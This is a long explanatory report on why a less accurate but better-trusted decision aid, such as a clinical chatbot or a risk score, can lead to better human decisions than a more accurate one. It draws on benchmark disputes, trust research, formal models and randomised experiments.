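# When a less accurate but trusted decision aid produces better outcomes than a more accurate one

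## What is being compared: accuracy, use and outcomes

A decision aid is a system that gives a person advice, a prediction or an alert while the person makes a decision. Examples include risk scores on hospital wards, sales forecasting software and medical chatbots. Developers usually compare aids by standalone accuracy, meaning how often an aid is right when tested without a human user. But people ignore some advice, misread some and follow some that they should have rejected, so the aid with the best test score may not lead to the best decisions. Some researchers go further and argue that a less accurate aid can do better in use than a more accurate one, because people adopt it and rely on it appropriately. *Inversion* here means such a reversal.

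A recent dispute over medical chatbots shows how accuracy and use can diverge. OpenEvidence is a language-model tool that answers doctors' clinical questions with references to the medical literature. In June 2026 researchers at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, published a comparison of OpenEvidence and a similar product, UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models. The general-purpose models scored higher on all three measures, according to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026). EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, and that GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6% on realistic healthcare conversations. The team's preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath,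 Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), had reported the same overall result with earlier models.

Doctors still use OpenEvidence, the lower-scoring tool, on a very large scale. Between January 2024 and June 2026, more than 950,000 US clinicians asked it 271 million questions, and 90% of its users return from one month to the next. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language digest for doctors, takes these figures from a study in the medical journal JAMA. Three of the study's authors work for the company that makes the tool.

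Both rankings are open to challenge. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. OpenEvidence ranked as the most accurate, with a share of wins 24.7 percentage points above its share of losses, while GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won, by 21.1 points. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company helped to collect the data and paid the physicians. But OpenEvidence also led, by less, on questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark that the NYU team had used too. The NYU team's own twelve blinded physicians preferred the general models. In a survey reported in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*, 83% of physicians used ChatGPT, 50% used Gemini and 36% used OpenEvidence,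 though the ChatGPT figure may include versions made for clinicians. There is almost no evidence on patient outcomes, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, sees too little to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health.

### From accuracy to outcome

Several steps separate an aid's test score from a patient's recovery, and two older aids help illustrate them. Doctors can estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death with the Pneumonia Severity Index (PSI), which uses 20 variables including blood gases, or with CURB-65, which uses five: confusion, urea level, respiratory rate, blood pressure and age. US guidelines recommend the PSI over CURB-65 because it better distinguishes patients who die from those who survive, according to AAFP's *Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, though the supporting evidence is of low quality. However, *The Battle of the Pneumonia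 Predictors*, a meta-analysis, reports identical sensitivity for the two scores and better specificity for CURB-65. For the sake of illustration, this comparison assumes that the guidelines are right and the PSI is more accurate.

A decision aid may be less accurate in practice than in testing. *Risk Prediction Models for Mortality in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* cites an Australian survey in which most physicians could not approximate PSI scores correctly, though they did better with CURB-65. Software that calculates the score removes this problem. A chatbot can also be less accurate in practice if users ask different kinds of questions from those its testers asked. About a third of the questions to OpenEvidence concern treatment and only 14% concern diagnosis, while most published evaluations concentrate on diagnosis and exam questions.

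Adoption is the share of eligible cases in which people consult the aid at all. Only 12% of the respiratory physicians and 35% of the emergency physicians in the Australian survey used the PSI always or frequently, although national guidelines recommended it. People may not notice that an aid is available, or may misjudge its value to them, according to *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002). A simpler score won't necessarily be widely adopted, because people must also want to use it. In *Impact of complex interventions on antibacterial therapy and etiological diagnostics*, one group of hospital doctors went through a campaign to improve pneumonia care, and their use of CURB-65 and a still shorter variant rose from zero to only 8.7%.

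Adherence is the share of consulted advice that people follow. A doctor may calculate a low risk score and still admit the patient, out of fear of the patient deteriorating or of legal trouble later. Higher adherence is not always better, because some of the advice is wrong. For example, two doctors might each follow 90 of 100 yes-or-no recommendations from an aid that is right in 90 of those cases. If one rejects exactly the ten wrong recommendations and the other rejects ten correct ones, the first gets all 100 cases right and the second gets 80. They have the same adherence but different assisted accuracy, which is the share of final decisions that are right when the aid is available. A short formula can derive assisted accuracy from the aid's accuracy, the user's own skill and the user's pattern of following and rejecting advice.

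The realised outcome is what happens after a decision, such as a death, a treatment error or a lost sale. A correct decision may not change it. Both pneumonia scores estimate the risk of death, but AAFP notes that they do not effectively determine what level of care a patient needs. An accurate estimate may therefore not help a doctor decide where to send the patient. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that nobody expects reference material as such to affect patient outcomes. If he is right, even a large difference in accuracy between two reference tools could leave patients' health unchanged.

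### Trust and reliance

Discussions of adoption and adherence often use the word "trust", which covers at least two different things. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See link the two with a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system fully but not have time to switch it on. Other researchers define trust as the willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is an intention. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions by supposing that people weigh the attitude against the risk they perceive, and that the result determines their willingness to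 depend on the system. On this account, a doctor can think well of a chatbot and still decline to rely on it for the dose of a dangerous drug. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) introduced the standard terms for reliance that goes wrong. *Use* is the neutral term for an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads people to stop monitoring the system or to make biased decisions. *Disuse* is the rejection of automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost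 much of the benefit.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and rejecting it when it is worse. This is hard because the person has to tell the two situations apart case by case, usually without knowing the right answer. Lee and See distinguish *calibration*, the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities, from *resolution*, how finely that trust varies with those capabilities. A user whose trust is well calibrated on average but has poor resolution will give the aid's best and worst advice much the same weight.

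Researchers have found that people tend to favour human judgment over algorithms in some situations and algorithms over human judgment in others. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave that name to people's habit of choosing a human forecaster over a better statistical model. In five studies, participants predicted how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by airline passengers, and then chose whether a model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study, and in the airline task the humans' errors were nearly twice as large. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. In three of the four studies that made the comparison, this clearly held even among participants who had seen the model beat the human. *Algorithm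 appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes the opposite tendency. Its experiments gave people identical numerical advice under different labels and measured how far they moved from their first estimate towards it. In one experiment, people moved 45% of the way when they believed that an algorithm had produced the advice, and 30% when they believed that other people had. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two tendencies appear under different conditions. Appreciation appears when lay people have not seen the algorithm make mistakes and the alternative is another person's advice. It is weaker when the alternative is the user's own estimate, and among professional forecasters, who were less accurate as a result. Aversion appears after people have seen the algorithm err. Logg and colleagues point out that the participants in Dietvorst's control groups, who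 had seen no errors, mostly chose the model.

Algorithm aversion alone does not explain inversion, because it should favor the more accurate of two algorithms. If people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, more of them should stop using the less accurate one. For the less accurate one to produce better outcomes, it must differ in some other way, such as how easy it is to use or how easily users can spot its mistakes.

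### Three claims and three comparisons

Arguments about accuracy and trust often mix up three claims that need different evidence. The *weak claim* is that an aid's standalone accuracy does not fully determine how useful it is. The steps from test score to outcome make this plausible, and an experiment in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it. Volunteers judged from video clips whether blood vessels in mouse brains were flowing or stalled, with advice from one of three simulated aids. The aids were equally accurate but made different kinds of mistake. The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels, so they could easily reject false alarms about stalls, and their accuracy improved with the aid that raised more false alarms and missed fewer stalls. The weak claim is still compatible with the more accurate aid producing better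 outcomes whenever two aids differ in accuracy.

The *strong claim*, called inversion, is that a less accurate aid can produce better results than a more accurate one with the same users. Supporting it requires a case in which ranking the aids by standalone accuracy gives the opposite order from ranking them by results.

The *trust claim* is a recommendation to give people the aid they trust most. It does not follow from the strong claim, because a less accurate aid might produce better outcomes if users reject its errors more readily, and those users may well trust it less. Trust also depends on features that have little to do with whether an answer is right. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, told Spichak that OpenEvidence gives better answers than the general models, and partly credited its layout and references. The editorial accompanying the JAMA study warned that a citation does not guarantee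 that the source was read correctly or that it is relevant to the patient. The crew of the Royal Majesty presumably trusted their navigation system before the ship ran aground.

An investigator can test any of these claims by comparing the human with the aid against the human alone, the aid alone, or the same humans with a rival aid. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a study in which experienced radiologists diagnosed lung cancer from scans with about 60% accuracy and an AI system with 80%. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the radiologists reach 72% with the system's help. They are then 12 points more accurate than they were alone, but 8 points less accurate than the system alone because they overruled good advice. In-Mind reports this pattern across fields from baggage screening to sports betting, and a meta-analysis of human-AI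 combinations supports it. Inkpen and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that the pair outperforms both the human and the AI, which here would require more than 80% accuracy.

None of these numbers is direct evidence for or against the strong claim. To test it, we would need to know how the same radiologists would perform with a different aid, one that is right only 75% of the time but, say, flags the scans on which it is unsure. If they reached 74% with it, they would do better with the less accurate aid, but without complementarity, since they would still be less accurate than the aid alone. If they reached 70%, they would do worse with it. Comparisons with the human alone and with the aid alone can show that users waste much of an aid's accuracy, which makes an inversion possible, but they cannot show that one occurs.

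Most of the available evidence compares aids only indirectly. Benchmarks measure the aid alone. Blinded ratings, such as those Feng and colleagues collected, measure experts' opinions of answers that don't affect any patient's treatment. Clinical trials can measure realised outcomes, but a trial of an aid against usual care compares it with the human alone, and two such trials of different aids will normally involve different doctors and patients. Records of deployed systems are the best source on adoption and adherence, but people often choose their own tools. If doctors who like OpenEvidence make better decisions than doctors who like ChatGPT, the difference may come from the doctors rather than the tools. Mathematical models can show under what conditions an inversion is possible, but not how often those conditions hold. A direct test would randomly assign comparable users to two aids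 of known and different accuracy, give them the same cases, and score their final decisions. Such experiments are fairly cheap to run in a laboratory, where participants have little at stake. Running one in a hospital and measuring patients' health costs far more, and Spichak found no such hospital data for either side in the dispute over OpenEvidence.

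## Models of how a less accurate aid can win

A short formula shows how the more accurate of two aids can lead to worse decisions. Suppose that a person forms an opinion on a case, reads the aid's advice, and then either keeps the opinion or switches to the advice. The advice makes a difference only when one of the two is right and the other is wrong. Following it gains a correct decision if the aid is right and the person is wrong, and loses one if the aid is wrong and the person is right. It follows that:

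assisted accuracy = h + P(aid right, human wrong) × r₁ − P(aid wrong, human right) × r₂

Here h is the person's accuracy without the aid, and each P is a share of all cases. The rate r₁ is how often the person follows the aid when it is right and they would have been wrong alone, and r₂ is how often they follow it when it is wrong and they would have been right alone. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first group of cases "exploitable" and the second "dangerous".

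A person who is right 70% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the aid's, can do better with an 80% accurate aid than with a 90% accurate one if they follow the less accurate aid more often. With the 90% accurate aid, the aid is right and the person wrong in 27% of cases (0.9 × 0.3), and the reverse is true in 7% (0.1 × 0.7). If the person follows the aid in 30% of both kinds of case, they gain 8.1 percentage points and lose 2.1, for an assisted accuracy of 76%. With the 80% accurate aid, the two shares are 24% and 14%. If the person follows this aid in 70% of both kinds of case, they gain 16.8 points and lose 9.8, for an assisted accuracy of 77%.

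The difference between the two shares always equals the aid's accuracy minus the person's, even if their errors are not independent. In this example, the difference is 20 points for the more accurate aid and 10 for the less accurate one. If someone follows advice at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by this difference multiplied by that rate. The less accurate aid therefore wins only if people follow it more than twice as often as the more accurate one, which is impossible if they follow the more accurate one at least half the time.

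People who can tell good advice from bad do much better. If users of the 80% aid follow its advice 80% of the time when it is right and only 20% of the time when it is wrong, they are correct 86.4% of the time. Users who follow the 90% aid half the time, whether or not its advice is right, are correct 80% of the time.

| Aid's standalone accuracy | r₁ (right advice) | r₂ (wrong advice) | Assisted accuracy |
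|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 30% | 76% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% | 77% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 86.4% |
| 90% | 80% | 20% | 90.2% |

As the last row shows, being selective does not by itself favour the less accurate aid. If errors are independent and the two rates are the same for both aids, the more accurate aid always wins. The less accurate aid can therefore win only if the aids, or the ways people use them, differ in some other respect. Researchers have modelled several such differences.

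### Advice that people will accept

People may reject the best advice because it looks wrong to them. *When Suboptimal Rules* (Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues, 2015) considers an adviser that knows the best answer and has to choose what to recommend to a sceptical user. The value of a piece of advice is the chance that the user adopts it, multiplied by how much it improves on what the user would have done otherwise. Slightly worse advice is then preferable if enough extra people accept it.

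One test case is a bidding game. A company's value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the owner knows it. The company is worth 1.6 times as much to the buyer, who makes a single offer, and the owner accepts any offer above the company's value to the owner. The buyer's best offer is zero, even though the company is worth more to the buyer, because any higher offer loses money on average if accepted. If the owner accepts an offer of 60, for example, the company's value to the owner must be between 0 and 60. That averages 30, which makes the company worth 48 on average to a buyer who has just paid 60.

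A buyer who offers 60 loses 7.2 on average, counting the times when the owner refuses. The adviser that Elmalech and colleagues designed would recommend an offer of 10.8, which loses only 0.23 on average. Suppose half of the buyers who would have offered 60 accept the best advice, which is to offer nothing. Advice to offer 10.8 then does better if at least 52% accept it. If more than 97% accept the best advice, the milder advice cannot do better even if everyone accepts it.

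Elmalech and colleagues call their calculation "a bit naive", since advice that a user rejects may still change what the user does. To apply it, a designer must also guess what people will find intuitive, and Elmalech and colleagues chose their formula for the milder advice because it seemed sensible. A more basic limitation is that their adviser has the right answer and is designed to shift its advice toward what users already believe. An aid that is less accurate because of poor data will not usually err in that direction, so users have no particular reason to find its advice more acceptable.

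In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that a less accurate aid can produce better outcomes even when people accept all advice at the same rate, provided that one decision leads to another. In their model, the user follows the recommended plan at each step with a fixed probability and otherwise falls back on usual practice. An ambitious plan is therefore risky, because the user may take the first step but not the second.

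Dieckow and Murena (2026) give a small example in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. A user can take a safe option worth 0.5 or move on to a second choice between options worth 1 and −1. The best plan is to move on and pick the option worth 1. Without help, this user takes the safe option, and would choose at random at the second choice. If the user accepts each suggestion with probability α, an aid that recommends the best plan yields (1 − α)/2 + α² on average. For α = 0.25 this is about 0.44, less than the 0.5 the user gets without help. Recommending the best plan beats giving no advice only if α is above 0.5. Below that, an aid that recommended the safe option would do better, although a user who always accepts suggestions would get only 0.5 from it instead of 1.

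Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that in medicine, the risky intermediate step could be a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing. They prove that for any rate of adherence between 0 and 100%, there is some problem in which recommending the best plan does worse than usual practice by an arbitrarily large margin. They constructed this worst case to make the point. They also prove that for any given problem, the best plan is still the best advice when adherence is high enough.

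How much adherence is needed for the best plan to also be the best advice depends on what people do when they ignore the aid. In a simplified simulation of drug dosing, the threshold was 82% if the fallback was always a low dose, but 20% if it was always a high dose. Ignoring adherence when choosing the advice reduced the achievable return by at most 6.5% in the first case and almost nothing in the second. When decisions are independent, as when a doctor makes a single decision for each of a series of unrelated patients, the best decision is also the best advice if people accept all advice at the same rate. The model is therefore of little use for studying a chatbot that answers one-off questions.

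### Effort and blame

The formula at the start treats the person's own accuracy as fixed, but someone who expects good advice may work less hard on their own opinion. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a user who either accepts the aid's answer or makes the effort to solve the problem themselves. A rational user accepts whenever the aid's chance of being right is at least their own chance minus a margin. That margin is the effort required divided by what is at stake in the decision.

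Suppose a user is right 70% of the time when they make the effort to decide for themselves, and will give up at most 5 percentage points of accuracy to avoid that effort. They will reject an aid that is right 60% of the time and stay at 70%, but they will accept one that is right 66% of the time and drop to 66%. The user is behaving sensibly, since the extra 4 points aren't worth the effort to them, but the less accurate aid still leads to more accurate decisions. The loss can't exceed 5 points, and this limit shrinks as the stakes rise. An aid that is right more than 70% of the time would lead to better outcomes than either of these aids.

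Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who has to decide whether a candidate is good. An aid gives the candidate a score between 0 and 1, and the more precise the aid, the more a high or low score reveals about the candidate. The recruiter can act on the score or make the effort to find out for certain. They act on the score when they would rather accept the risk of error than make that effort.

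Dell'Acqua proves that a more precise aid can make the recruiter's decisions less accurate. The recruiter is always right with a useless aid, because they always investigate, and with a perfect aid, because they don't need to. Between these extremes, they sometimes act on a score that is convincing but wrong, so joint accuracy falls and then rises as the aid becomes more precise.

Suppose half of the candidates are good and effort costs a fifth as much as a correct decision is worth. Dell'Acqua's equations then give a joint accuracy of 98.6% with an aid that is right 65% of the time and 96.0% with one that is right 75% of the time. Joint accuracy is lowest, at 95.6%, when the aid is right about 80% of the time, and is back up to 97.8% with a 94% accurate aid.

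These results depend heavily on the assumption that effort guarantees a right answer. A recruiter who investigates every candidate is never wrong, so an aid can save them work but cannot improve their decisions. Dell'Acqua made this assumption for simplicity and notes that relaxing it would turn the U into a J, with the best results at the high-precision end. Suppose that effort makes the recruiter right only 90% of the time and is half as burdensome as before, so that they act on the same scores. Joint accuracy then dips from 90% with a useless aid to about 89.5% with one that is right just under 70% of the time. It returns to 90% with a 75% accurate aid and rises to close to 94% with an 87.5% accurate one. The inversion remains, but it is tiny and affects only aids much less accurate than the recruiter.

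Dell'Acqua uses the same assumption to derive a second theorem, that algorithm aversion improves joint decisions. People who underrate the aid investigate more often, and in this model investigating always improves accuracy. Dell'Acqua points out that the model therefore excludes overconfident users who reject advice from an aid that is better than they are.

An employer might try to restore effort by paying for correct decisions. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any given amount of effort grows without limit as the aid approaches perfection, because careful and careless workers then get almost the same results. However, a nearly perfect aid also leaves few errors for a careful worker to catch. Effort also depends on how capable workers think the aid is. In the model from *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI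 Collaboration* (2026), workers misjudge this, which affects whether a better aid improves the joint result.

Fear of blame can make a less accurate aid produce better outcomes even when thinking takes no effort. In *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024), the user and the aid each receive a noisy signal about which of two answers is correct, and one answer is known to be more common. If the two are about equally skilled, a user who cares only about being right should choose the more common answer whenever they disagree. But a user who is wrong alone may get more blame than one who is wrong along with the aid.

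Lagziel and Tsodikovich give an example in which the common answer is correct 60% of the time and the user's own signal 80% of the time. The user gains half as much by departing from the aid when it is wrong as they lose by departing from it when it is right. While the aid is less than 75% accurate, the user combines both signals, and up to 81% of decisions are correct. Once the aid's accuracy passes 75%, the user copies it, and the share of correct decisions drops to 75%. The aid must reach 81% accuracy to make up the loss. The drop disappears if this gain and loss are equal, so an employer could in principle remove it by changing how people are blamed and rewarded.

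### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

An aid can help users be selective by reporting its confidence in each answer. This works only if its confidence is higher when it is right. Researchers call this property metacognitive sensitivity, and it is called confidence sensitivity here. It differs from calibration. An aid that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to reject. Developers can often correct poor calibration after training, but improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model itself.

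*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) measures sensitivity by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative, and 1 means it separates right from wrong perfectly. In the paper's simplest model, the user is equally likely to be right on every question. The user follows the aid whenever its confidence implies a better chance of being right than their own, and otherwise trusts their own answer.

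For an aid with accuracy a, the rates in the general formula become r₁ = 1 − Φ(k) and r₂ = 1 − Φ(k + d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a score into a probability. The gap d is the difference, in standard deviations, between the aid's typical confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, and it equals √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC). The threshold k is (logit h − logit a)/d − d/2, where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds.

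A user who is right 60% of the time might have an aid that is right only 55% of the time but has an AUC of 0.99. Then d is about 3.29 and k about −1.58. The user follows 94% of the aid's right answers and only 4% of its wrong ones, and reaches an accuracy of about 80%. If the same user instead has an aid that is right 66% of the time but has an AUC of 0.5, they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The best they can do is follow it every time, which gives 66%. The less accurate aid leads to accuracy almost 14 points higher, even though it is less accurate than the user.

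This inversion is far larger than those in the models of effort, but it comes from comparing an aid with near-perfect sensitivity to one with none. If the 66% aid had an AUC of about 0.93, it would match the 55% aid, and with an AUC of 0.99 it would raise the user's accuracy to 84%. An aid with uninformative confidence would also match the 55% aid if it were right 80% of the time.

Aids that developers would seriously consider may rarely differ much in sensitivity. Li and Steyvers examined 102 language model variants on a reading comprehension test and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC, so the more accurate models usually had more informative confidence too. Exceptions included three versions of Meta's Llama with low accuracy and high AUC.

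The model also assumes an ideal user, who knows their own chance of being right and exactly what the aid's confidence implies. Li and Steyvers therefore describe its predictions as an upper bound, although real users in an experiment they ran did better with the less accurate aid. A user who cannot interpret the confidence, or doesn't look at it, gets little of the benefit. An inversion is also impossible when the user is only guessing, because they should then follow the aid every time, and the more accurate aid wins regardless of its sensitivity.

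### Evidence that the user already has

The calculations for the general formula and for confidence assumed that the human's and the aid's errors are independent. But a doctor and an aid may make related errors if they use the same X-ray or learned from the same textbooks. Kong and colleagues model this by dividing the evidence into cues, each of which points noisily to one of two answers. The human and the aid each have some of the cues, and *overlap* is the share of the aid's cues that the human also has.

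Capability is the amount of evidence a person or aid holds. A person or aid with capability τ is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), so a person with a capability of 1 is right 76.0% of the time. People who know which evidence they share with the aid can avoid counting it twice. Many people do count it twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect. They treat the aid's agreement with them as confirmation even when both have relied on the same cue.

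At full overlap, the aid provides no new information. A user who trusts it completely and ignores the overlap still adds its evidence to their own, and is right with probability Φ((1 + A)/√(2(1 + 3A))), where A is the aid's capability. With a capability of 0.1, the aid is right 59% of the time and the user 75.2%. Raising the capability to one third increases the aid's accuracy to 66% but lowers the user's to 74.8%.

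So a better aid lowers the user's accuracy, but by less than half a percentage point, or roughly one more wrong decision in every 200. Accuracy is lowest at this point. It rises again with a still better aid and returns to 76.0% when the aid is as capable as the user. Even at its lowest, accuracy is little more than one point below what the user achieves alone.

Kong and colleagues show that a more capable aid can do harm only if the overlap exceeds 1 − trust/2, where trust is the weight the user gives the aid's evidence divided by the proper weight. For a user with full trust, the overlap must be above one half. For a user who gives the aid a quarter of the proper weight, it must be above seven eighths. The team estimates a far lower overlap than that for one group of chatbot users. Distrust therefore partly protects against double counting, though it also wastes good advice from a strong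 aid. A user who handles the overlap correctly never does worse with the aid than without it.

An aid that shares most of its evidence with the user also cannot be much more accurate than the user. To be right 90% of the time, an aid would need more than three times as much evidence as the user in this example has. The user could then hold at most 30% of the aid's evidence, too little for double counting to outweigh the new information.

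The less accurate aid can win by much more if the two aids differ in how much their evidence overlaps with the person's. Suppose that one aid is right 69% of the time and uses only evidence that the person lacks, while the other is right 75% of the time but shares 90% of its evidence with the person. According to the same equations, a user who trusts both fully and neglects the overlap reaches 80.7% accuracy with the first and 76.3% with the second. Correcting for the overlap would raise the second figure only to 76.4%. The less accurate aid therefore wins here even if the user makes no mistake, because it tells them more that they did not know. Kong and colleagues accordingly recommend that aids be trained to supply what people miss, which can improve joint decisions without making the aid itself more accurate.

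### Errors that users can predict

Users can also choose when to follow an aid without any confidence score, if they learn from experience where it goes wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) uses the term *error boundary* for the rule that separates the cases in which an aid fails from the rest. In a task with coloured shapes, for example, the aid might fail on every blue square. Users who have noticed this can override it on blue squares and follow it otherwise.

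An update can make users' knowledge of when an aid fails out of date. For example, an aid might be right in 80% of cases and fail in one recognisable type of case, which makes up the other 20%. Users who are right 70% of the time handle those cases themselves and follow the aid in the rest, so they get 80% + 0.2 × 70% = 94% of all cases right. The developer then releases a version that is right 90% of the time. It gets the old problem cases right but makes new errors in a tenth of all cases, scattered among those where users had learned to rely on it. Users who keep their old habits still handle the old problem cases themselves, which gives them 14% of the total right, and follow the aid in everything else, which gives them another 70%. Their accuracy therefore falls from 94% to 84%, even though the aid's own accuracy has risen by 10 points.

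A *compatible* update introduces no new errors. If the developer had instead halved the old problem area, so that the aid failed only on small blue squares, the same users would have stayed at 94% at first, then risen to 97% once they noticed that they could rely on it for large blue squares. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* therefore proposes retraining methods that penalise new errors but give up some accuracy.

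How long the older, less accurate version stays ahead depends on whether users can learn to recognise the new version's errors. If those errors also follow a pattern, users will eventually reach 97% with the incompatible update, so its harm is temporary. If they follow no pattern, users can do no better than accept every answer and be right 90% of the time, which is above 84% but below the 94% they had before. The older version then remains better, even after users adapt, until a successor exceeds 94%.

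In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues apply similar reasoning to how developers train an aid. Their user either accepts a recommendation or spends time solving the problem. The aid's accuracy doesn't matter on cases the user solves, so it can make sense to give up some accuracy on those cases for more accuracy on the ones where users accept its recommendation. Bansal and colleagues train models to maximise the expected value of the joint decision, which depends on the user's skill, the time it takes to solve a problem and how serious mistakes are. On several real datasets, the most accurate model did not always have the highest expected value. They describe the accuracy worth giving up as "slight", and the calculation depends on correctly predicting when users will accept advice.

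A single aid may not be able to both earn users' trust and correct their mistakes, because advice that agrees with users builds trust but adds little, and users may reject advice that corrects them. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proposes switching between two specialised models, one for each purpose. Although each is less accurate than a standard model, the combination raised joint human-AI accuracy by up to 9% over the standard model.

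### When inversion disappears

In all of these models, the person either contributes something to the decision or controls whether anyone uses the advice. If the person does neither, assisted accuracy equals the aid's standalone accuracy, so the more accurate aid must win. The benefit of the person's contribution is also limited, because even a user who always knows when to follow the aid will be wrong when their own answer and the aid's are both wrong. If their errors are independent, a user who is right 70% of the time can reach at most 94% accuracy with an 80% accurate aid. A second aid that is more than 94% accurate will do better than this if people always follow it, but may still lose if they follow it only some of the time.

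How a developer should respond to an inversion depends on why the weaker aid wins. If it wins because it has more informative confidence, more new evidence or more predictable errors, the stronger aid could in principle be given the same advantage, and would then usually do better. In Li and Steyvers's model, the stronger aid, which is 66% accurate, produces better outcomes as soon as its confidence is nearly as informative as the weaker aid's. In these cases the weaker aid is the right choice only if nobody can improve the stronger one in time or at a reasonable cost. In the models of effort and blame, however, higher accuracy itself leads people to stop thinking. A developer cannot fix this by giving the stronger aid the weaker one's other qualities, and an employer would have to change what people gain from checking the aid's advice.

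## Experiments in which the weaker aid did better, and their critics

Three experiments randomly assigned people to more and less accurate aids, and people made better decisions with a less accurate one. Each tests a different explanation from the models: informative confidence, advice that people will accept, and effort. Some provide much stronger evidence than others. Two related experiments raised people's accuracy or their use of an aid without making the aid's answers worse. In two more, people preferred or trusted the advice that helped them less.

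### Confidence that shows users what to reject

Li and Steyvers tested their model on 110 people in the United States. Each participant watched 100 three-second animations of falling dots in four colours and had to name the most common colour, which had 150 dots against 100 for each of the others. They gave an answer, saw the aid's answer and its stated confidence, and could then change their answer. The correct colour appeared after every trial, so they could learn how reliable the aid's confidence was.

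Each participant worked with one of five aids. Four were right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. The fifth was right only 55% of the time, about as often as participants were without help, but its confidence was almost always higher when it was right than when it was wrong.

| Aid's standalone accuracy | Confidence sensitivity (AUC) | Users' accuracy before advice | Users' accuracy after advice |
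|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The 55% aid led to better decisions than three of the 66% aids, and all three differences were statistically significant. In effect, it answered a little over half of the questions and left the rest to the user. People who got 66% accurate advice with useless confidence scores couldn't tell from the scores when to rely on it, and they were about as accurate as the aid.

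This is a real inversion, and the clearest of the three. But the 55% aid only tied with the 66% aid whose confidence was equally informative. Users of that 66% aid also started from a lower level, so they gained 25 percentage points, compared with 21 for users of the 55% aid. Higher accuracy therefore did not itself make outcomes worse. Each aid had only 21 to 23 users, and the researchers set its accuracy and sensitivity. The less accurate aid did better because people could tell which of its answers to reject, which supports the strong claim but not the trust claim.

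### Same answers, presented differently

An aid's stated confidence also affects how often people listen to it. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a Reddit comment, or a person's income level from census data. Participants chose between two answers on a sliding scale, saw advice, and could then move the slider. In a first round of data collection, they moved it only about half the time.

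The researchers trained a model on these responses to predict how people would react to advice, then used it to find the confidence levels that would lead to the best final answers. The resulting aid overstated its confidence. For example, it might report 80% instead of 70%. For each task, they recruited 50 new participants and gave them either the original or the exaggerated version. Exaggeration raised accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, according to Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022). When the team repeated two of the tasks with people in the UK, accuracy rose by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

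Despite that headline, this is only a partial case of inversion, because the exaggeration made only the aid's calibration worse. Both versions gave the same answers, so they had the same standalone accuracy. The exaggeration also kept the confidence scores in the same order, so it didn't change the aid's sensitivity.

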